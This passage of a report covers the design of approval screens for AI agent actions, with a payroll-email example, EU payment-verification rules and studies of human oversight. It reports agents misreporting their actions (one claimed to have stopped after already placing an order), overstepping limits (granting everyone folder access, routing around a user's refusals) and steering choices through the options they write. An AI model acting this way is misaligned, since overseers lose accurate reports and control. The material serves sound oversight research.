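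In one example, a traveller needs a connecting flight, and the agent prefers Path A, which is cheaper and has a one-hour layover. With an ordinary prompt, the traveller might approve it without considering that they could miss the connection. The proposed screen would show that Path A has a 30% risk of delay and set it beside Path B, a later flight that has a longer layover, costs $50 more and has no risk of delay. Path D goes to a different airport, which the traveller may not have considered.

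Taking the comparison's figures at face value, paying the extra $50 makes sense on average if avoiding a delay is worth more than about $167 to the traveller. But every flight has some risk of delay, and while airline records could support the 30% figure, a language model might make it up. The agent can't try out each booking in a sandbox, as Caper can with a shell command, so every outcome on the screen would be a prediction.

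He and Lim acknowledge that simulations may be wrong or too optimistic, and that comparing several futures takes effort. A designer would have to choose how far ahead to look, how many paths to show and how much detail to give. Looking further ahead reveals more consequences but adds guesswork. He and Lim did not test their proposal with people.

### A test with three answers, on models

No published experiment appears to have offered people a safer alternative to a single agent action and measured what they chose. Volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues could only approve or deny each action, and the alternatives in the ConLeash study were lasting permissions. The closest controlled test used six language models instead of people.

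*SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 pairs of situations in which an agent is about to act, for example by uploading a file. The two situations in a pair differ in one fact that makes the action safe or unsafe, such as whether a policy permits the upload. In half of the trials, the model could only take the action or stop, while in the other half it could also choose a different action. The researchers also varied whether they presented the choice as a checkpoint or as the next step in an ongoing task.

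The score measures how much more often a model took the action when it was safe than when it was unsafe. It is the legitimate approval rate minus the unsafe approval rate, so a model that took 90% of the safe actions and 30% of the unsafe ones would score 60. The table shows how the score changed when the models could choose a different action. These changes are calculated from the average effects and interactions in the paper.

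| Model | Framed as a checkpoint | Framed as the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | −19 points | −7 points |
| Mistral | −10 | +18 |
| Gemma | −3 | +16 |
| DeepSeek | −8 | −32 |
| GLM | −10 | +3 |
| MiniMax | −8 | +8 |

The checkpoint framing is more like an approval prompt. Under it, all six models became worse at separating safe actions from unsafe ones when they could also choose a different action, though a change as small as Gemma's could be chance. With the other framing, four models improved and two got worse. The models chose a different action in only 111 of 43,200 responses, or about one in 200 of those where they had the option, so merely having a third choice changed how they chose between the other two.

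People may not respond as the model did. The third choice was also another action, not necessarily a safer way to reach the same goal, and the researchers recorded only the model's first response, before anything ran. The experiment therefore can't show whether a well-chosen alternative would prevent harm or complete the task. It does show that adding an option isn't always harmless, even if nobody picks it.

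Two studies with people are more encouraging, though neither involved approving a risky action. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game about containing wildfires. Players who chose from a shortlist picked by an AI system did about 30% better than players on their own, and over 2% better than the AI system playing alone. The system was much better at the game than unaided players, so its shortlist probably accounts for most of the gain. An agent that misunderstands its user's goal would supply a worse list.

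*Morae* (2025) tested an agent that pauses when a task involves a choice and lets the user decide. All ten participants, who were blind or had low vision, preferred it to two other agents, although the pauses made tasks take longer. One participant wanted to know how confident the agent was in the options it suggested.

### Objections to alternatives written by agents

A poor alternative can distract people from the decision. Someone trying to free space on a full office drive might consider an option to archive files, choose it, and gain no space because the archive is on the same drive. Designers can reduce this problem by showing an alternative only when there is some evidence that it would do what the person asked, and by keeping "Deny" on the screen.

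People may also accept a recommended option without thinking, as they seem to have done with Chrome's promoted safe button. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants why they had accepted an agent's wrong answers, several said its process had seemed reasonable. An alternative with a sensible explanation could be just as persuasive.

Leaving out the recommendation wouldn't necessarily make people more careful, though. The prompts in Yan's study recommended nothing, and people who judged every action still allowed 40% of the overreach. If many people are going to click without much thought, it is better for them to click an option that really is reversible. Alternatives can also be useful to people who don't choose them. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study liked seeing the assumptions behind the agent's work, partly because these showed what other options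 there were, and some used the assumptions to find errors.

The most serious worry is that an agent can steer the decision through the options it writes. In *SEAM* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, one agent stopped before booking a spa treatment that was unsafe for a guest. It offered to book the treatment for someone else, look for a safe one, or go ahead anyway. Stopping was the right decision, and looking for a safe treatment may have been a good option, but the agent didn't offer to book nothing. Another agent in the study told its user that it had stopped because of a safety concern, although it had already placed the order. A user who was given options after such a message would be deciding about an action that had already happened.

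An agent that proposes a single action frames the decision even more narrowly, however, and may not tell the user about a safer option it has identified. In one case from *Just Do It!?* (2025), an agent noted in its reasoning that only the owner should have access to a folder, then gave everyone on the computer full access. A screen that required the agent to list other options might have shown the user the safer setting.

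Some options can come from fixed software instead of the agent, such as "Do nothing" and a box for the user's own answer. In its guide for developers, Anthropic suggests adding an "Other" choice to the two to four options that Claude writes for a clarifying question. The software can also treat whichever option the user picks as a new tool call and check it before it runs. An agent then couldn't get a riskier action approved by describing it as the safer one, unless the check missed the danger too.

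## What a preview should show and what it should leave out

Someone deciding whether to approve an action, deny it or choose a safer alternative needs a few facts and has little time to read them. Other details wouldn't help them decide, and displaying them could do harm. A hypothetical request to email payroll data raises both problems.

### A payroll file and an outside accountant

A manager tells an agent, "Send our accountant a list of who is in the pension plan." The accountant, Marta, works for another firm. The agent finds a payroll spreadsheet that includes pension membership and proposes to email her the whole file. The approval prompt might read:

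> Email employees' salaries outside the company
> To: marta@harlow-accounts.example (you have never emailed this address)
> File: november.xlsx
> Contains: names, start dates, pension membership, salaries
> People affected: at least 48
> Undo: not possible after sending
> You asked: "Send our accountant a list of who is in the pension plan."
> Not known: whether this is your accountant's address; what is on the file's password-protected second sheet
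> Approve / Deny / Save a draft without the salary column

The "To" line gives the full address from the tool call, because the address determines where the email goes and a label such as "Marta (accountant)" could be attached to any address. A new address gives the manager a reason to compare it with the one on Marta's last invoice, though it isn't a bad sign in itself.

The file's name reveals little, so the preview also lists the kinds of data inside. Software can often identify these from the column headings, but if the salary column is headed "Amount", the software must also check the values.

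A preview should show how many people an action affects, so that the reader can see the scale of a possible mistake. Sending one payslip to the wrong person and sending everyone's payslips can look almost identical as tool calls. The software should count people rather than rows, because someone with two jobs may have two rows. Here the count can only be a minimum, because the protected sheet might also list former employees.

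*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that a prompt show whether and how the user can undo an action. If the mail program holds each message for 30 seconds before sending it, the reversibility line could read "possible for 30 seconds".

Quoting the manager's own words puts the pension list next to the salaries, so the mismatch is easy to spot. The preview doesn't call the salaries a mistake, because Marta may have a good reason to need them.

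The preview includes a "Not known" line because people easily miss it when an agent fills a gap with a guess. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people to use a web agent for several tasks, including working out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of the six users noticed. A line reading "Child's price: not found, estimated" would have shown them the guess. In later sessions, people also wanted to know whether the agent had failed to find something or had found evidence against it. For the payroll email, a user who sees "could not confirm this address" should make a quick check, while one who sees "differs from the address on Marta's invoices" has a reason to stop.

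### What the draft does, and what "Deny" means

If the manager chooses the draft, the software copies the readable sheet, deletes the salary column and attaches the copy to an unsent email. The manager can look it over and phone Marta to confirm her address before sending it. This takes a few minutes, but it deals with the unconfirmed address as well as the salaries. Four of the 12 people in the aquarium sessions similarly wanted to be able to propose an alternative when the agent paused for approval, not just accept or reject its suggestion.

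Deleting the salary column may not remove the information. If the sheet also listed monthly pension contributions, and everyone paid in 5% of their salary, a contribution of €200 would reveal a salary of €4,000 a month. The software therefore needs to examine the copy and build a new preview for it. If Marta's job is to run the payroll, she needs the salaries, so the original option has to stay on the screen.

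"Deny" is ambiguous too. The manager might mean that the address is wrong, or that salary data should never leave the company. An agent that assumed only the address was wrong could share the same spreadsheet with Marta through an online folder. After one developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and took another route, and the developer couldn't tell whether it respected those refusals. The researchers want tools to let people say whether they are refusing one action or ruling out an approach. After "Deny", the payroll prompt could offer "Not this address" and "Don't send salaries to anyone".

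### What practitioners look for

The researchers behind *Let the Agent Do It?* interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

| Answer | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|
| Checks requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Is less likely to grant a request that doesn't fit the task | 67.3% |
| Checks unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
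| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Wants lasting records or logs of what the agent did | 57.9% |
| Wants to see more clearly what the agent has accessed | 45.8% |

These answers support showing the kind of data, the possible damage and the original request, but they are weaker evidence about how people behave. In Yan's simulated day with an assistant, only 10 of 35 people set a "never" rule for private data, though these participants were members of the public, not practitioners.

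The survey also suggests putting the consequence in the title. Only 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skim them and 25.2% said they focus on the command or title. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, a 2026 paper about the summaries that agents write of their own work, describes a similar finding from interviews with 17 developers, whose oversight consisted largely of spot checks. The payroll prompt is therefore titled "Email employees' salaries outside the company", because someone who read only "Send email" would not learn that salaries were being sent outside the company.

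More detail could make a preview less useful. Of all the practitioners surveyed, 67.0% said they check an agent's reasoning or logs, but 42.1% said they sometimes cut this short or skip it because of time, fatigue or too much information. The researchers conclude that tools should make the important parts easier to find. People would probably also skim or skip a preview with 20 fields.

### Details to keep off the screen

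The manager needs to know that the file contains salaries, but not that a particular colleague earns €4,100 a month. The person approving emails may have no right to see other people's pay, and a colleague may be looking at the same screen during a video call. Most practitioners also want lasting records, but a log of past prompts would keep a copy of every salary the prompts displayed.

Leaving out the values removes evidence. The first few rows of a file can reveal an error that a summary repeats, as with the raw invoice rows in report.csv. A reasonable compromise is to show the column headings and one sample row with the values masked. A manager who needs the figures and has permission to see them can open the spreadsheet.

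Passwords don't pose this tradeoff, because nobody has to read a password to decide whether it should leave the company. The preview only needs to show "Contains: 1 password", much as Caper's report gives the type of a detected secret but not its value. It is safer still if the software never reads the password. Joshi proposes hiding the places where logins are stored from every tool an agent can use, though Joshi's own harness did not yet do this.

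Many approval requests will reach people on their phones, where notifications can appear on the lock screen. A notification that reads "Email 48 salaries to Marta?" would reveal private business to anyone nearby. A safer one is "An agent needs your approval. Unlock to review." It should have no "Approve" button, because the person can't yet see what they would be approving. However, this wording makes an urgent request look the same as a trivial one. Adding the agent's deadline for an answer would help without revealing what the request is about.

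### Seeing the amount and the payee

European payment law already requires banks to make payers aware of the amount and the payee when they approve a remote electronic payment. The rule, Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), applies when a bank has to confirm the payer's identity with two kinds of proof, such as a phone and a fingerprint. The payer's approval produces a code that is valid only for that amount and payee, so if someone approves €500 for a plumber and either detail then changes, the code no longer works. The regulation calls this dynamic linking.

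An approval prompt for an agent could work the same way, with the approval tied to the recipient and the attachment's contents. The software could store a digital fingerprint of the file's contents and ask for approval again if the fingerprint changed. Checking only the file's name would miss a change such as a colleague adding bank details to november.xlsx after the manager approved it.

The regulation also deals with two situations that agents often face. When the final amount isn't known in advance, the approval covers a maximum the payer has accepted. An agent booking a flight could ask for permission to spend "up to €300". For a batch of payments, the code covers the total amount and the list of payees. Under that clause alone, €100 could move from one payee to another undetected, because the total and the list would stay the same. For the same reason, someone approving a batch of emails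 needs to see which attachment goes to which person, not just separate lists of recipients and files.

Banks may skip this approval for remote payments of up to €30, subject to a limit on either the total amount or the number of payments since the last full check. They may also skip it for payees on a trusted list that the payer approved with the full check. Both exemptions reduce the number of prompts, and the trusted list resembles a scoped permission.

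The rules also require banks to mask passwords and other login details when displaying them. After a failed login or payment approval, banks must not reveal which proof of identity was wrong, because that could help someone who is guessing.

The comparison has limits. Almost every payment has an amount and a payee, and these are usually the most important facts about it, but no two facts are the most important for every email, deletion and shell command. Making a payer "aware" of the payee also doesn't guarantee that they read the name, and the regulation is a legal standard, so it isn't evidence that people notice mistakes.

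### What a payee check discloses

*Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) requires banks to compare the payee's name with the account number before the payer can authorise a euro transfer. Previously, banks sent money to whatever account number the payer entered and did not have to check the name. The requirement has applied to banks in the euro area since 9 October 2025, and most banks in other EU countries have until 9 July 2027 to comply.

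The payer's bank sends the name and account number to the payee's bank, which compares them with its own records. How much the payer then learns about the account holder depends on the result.

| Result | What the bank must tell the payer | What this reveals about the holder |
|---|---|---|
| Match | No warning | The name the payer entered is right |
| Near match | The name registered to the account | The holder's name |
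| Mismatch | The money may go to an account that the named payee doesn't hold | The holder isn't the person named |

Suppose a payer enters "Liz Brandt" and the account belongs to Elisabeth Brandt. The bank shows "Elisabeth Brandt", and the payer can probably tell it is the same person. If the account belongs to Omar Haddad instead, the payer learns only that the name is wrong. If the bank showed his name, anyone could find out who holds an account by entering its number with a made-up name. The European Union's reasons for revealing the name in a near match are to avoid needless obstacles and to help the payer decide. It requires banks to do this in line with data protection law.

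Finextra's *EPC publishes Verification of Payee scheme rulebook* describes a system in which the payee's bank sends the registered name only when there is a close match, and otherwise sends just the result. If the payer's bank doesn't receive the registered name, it can't accidentally display it. An agent's preview could work the same way. A program that reads the payroll file could pass on only "salaries, 48 people", so the approval screen couldn't leak anyone's salary.

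Sometimes the check can't be completed, for example because the other bank doesn't respond. According to *Key Challenges for VOP Matching Checks* (2025), guidance from the Euro Banking Association, the payer must then get the same warning they would get after a mismatch, about where the money might go, so missing information never looks like a match. The "Not known" line in the payroll preview has the same purpose.

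The payer can go ahead after any of these results. But someone who ignores a warning may lose the right to a refund, and the bank has to explain this. If the bank doesn't do the check properly and the money goes to the wrong account, it must refund the money. Agent products have no comparable rule for who pays when a preview is wrong. Such a rule would give their makers a strong reason to get previews right.

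A match confirms only that the account is in the given name, so a fraudster who collects money in an account under their own name will pass the check. Similarly, confirming that an address is Marta's doesn't establish whether she should receive everyone's salary.

### Faster checking, misplaced confidence

The evidence that a well-organised screen can mislead people comes mainly from the controlled study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues described earlier. Each of the 12 participants judged eight answers, half of them wrong. For four answers they saw only the agent's steps and screenshots, and for the other four they also saw a list of the task's requirements. With the list, they caught errors about 40 seconds faster but felt more confident when they accepted a wrong answer.

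The averages in the paper make it possible to work out how many answers people got wrong.

| | Steps only | Steps and list |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer, out of 7 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The list didn't help people catch any more errors. Overall accuracy rose slightly, only because people with the list accepted two right answers that people rejected without it.

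The confidence ratings are more worrying. With only the steps, people felt less sure when accepting a wrong answer than when accepting a right one, and that doubt could have prompted them to recheck. With the list, they felt equally sure in both cases, so their confidence no longer helped identify which answers to recheck.

With so few participants, the interval for the time saving includes zero, and the interval for the rise in misplaced confidence barely excludes it. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many checked the answer by doing the task themselves, which few people would do for an everyday approval. Their checking may have hidden a difference in accuracy.

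The researchers suspect that the green check marks were partly to blame, because they also appeared beside requirements that the agent only believed it had met. One participant said the mark made the system seem "100% confident".

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar problem among 36 people overseeing agents. They tested and looked over the agents' work, but none of these checks gave them the evidence needed to spot a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, while the share of defects they found varied a lot. The paper argues that people need help recognising when their evidence can't support the conclusion they are about to draw. For the payroll file, listing "what is on the second sheet" under "Not known" is an attempt to give this help, so that the manager knows the list of data types is incomplete.

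### Whether to show a verdict

A preview could go further and display "Safe", "Risky" or "We recommend the draft". One argument for this is that people spend little time on prompts. The Chrome redesign showed that a prominent recommendation can change what people do even when they don't understand the danger. The software may also have information the manager lacks, such as a company rule against emailing salaries. If it has found a clear violation, the manager shouldn't have to work that out from eight lines of facts.

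The argument against showing a verdict is that it may be wrong. A wrong warning usually just makes the person look again, but a wrong "Safe" removes their reason to check the action. The software also often lacks the deciding fact. It can detect salaries in the attachment, but it may have no record that Marta took over the payroll last week. If people learn to click whatever the software recommends, their approval adds nothing to the automated check. The Cumulative Consent Ledger states an action's consequence without recommending an answer.

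The payroll preview could take a middle course, as the payee check does. The bank answers a question that its records can settle, warns what a mismatch could lead to, and leaves the decision to the payer. The preview could show "Company policy forbids emailing salaries outside the company" and link to the policy. It could also recommend the draft when the draft clearly fits the request, as it does here. But it shouldn't display a general "safe" label, because checking a file and an address can't establish that an action is safe overall.

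If harmful requests usually come with a warning, people will take a screen without one as approval. Keeping the "Not known" line on every preview might reduce this effect, but people might also stop reading the line. None of these studies tested this.

### Whether to show the agent's reasons

Suppose the agent adds, "Marta asked for the full payroll file on Tuesday." If true, this could change the manager's decision, and the manager couldn't learn it from anything else on the screen. People also find it hard to judge an agent's work without an account of how the agent reached its result. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three kinds of summary in a separate study, participants given only a list of requirements and assumptions went back to the agent's full record more often than those given a flowchart of its steps. Some participants caught errors because they noticed that a step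 they expected was missing.

The same sessions also provide the best evidence against relying on the agent's account.

| Summary | Correct judgements when the agent's answer was wrong | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 391 seconds |
| Short text with links to evidence | 52% | 390 seconds |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 525 seconds |

People did worst with the flowchart, which emphasized the agent's process most. Those who accepted wrong answers often said the process had looked reasonable. But a sensible series of steps can end in a wrong answer, just as a harmful email can come with a sensible reason. Each summary was used with different tasks, so harder questions may explain some of the gap in performance. The list also took the longest to use.

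In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 62.6% of the practitioners surveyed said they had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed. Anthropic's auto mode withholds the agent's explanations from the model that checks its actions. A person may need more protection from a persuasive explanation than that model does, or may need less, because they may remember whether Marta really asked for the file.

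It is probably best to show the reason below the facts, label it as the agent's, and check what can be checked. If software finds Marta's message, the preview can link to it. If not, the line could read "Agent's explanation, not confirmed: Marta asked for this file." Joshi makes a similar choice about order, putting the harness's own reason for asking at the top of the approval request.

### Who writes the preview

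A preview written by the agent can't correct the agent's own mistake. An agent that has misunderstood the request may honestly describe the payroll file as "the pension list". *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) lists "an independent basis for judgment" among the requirements for overseeing an agent as it works, and adds that a person in the loop isn't a meaningful control if they receive the wrong evidence. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) found that language models acting as approvers made better decisions when the approval card came from the actual tool call rather than the agent's description.

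Ordinary software can write most of the payroll preview. It can copy the address and file name from the tool call, quote the manager's request from the conversation, and look up whether the email tool allows a message to be recalled. Listing the types of data in the file is harder. A program can recognise a column of salaries, but only a language model is likely to recognise the medical information in a long letter about an employee's sick leave. That model should be separate from the agent and should read the file, not the agent's summary of it. It can still make mistakes, so the line could read "Appears to contain medical information", with a link to the letter for anyone allowed to open it.
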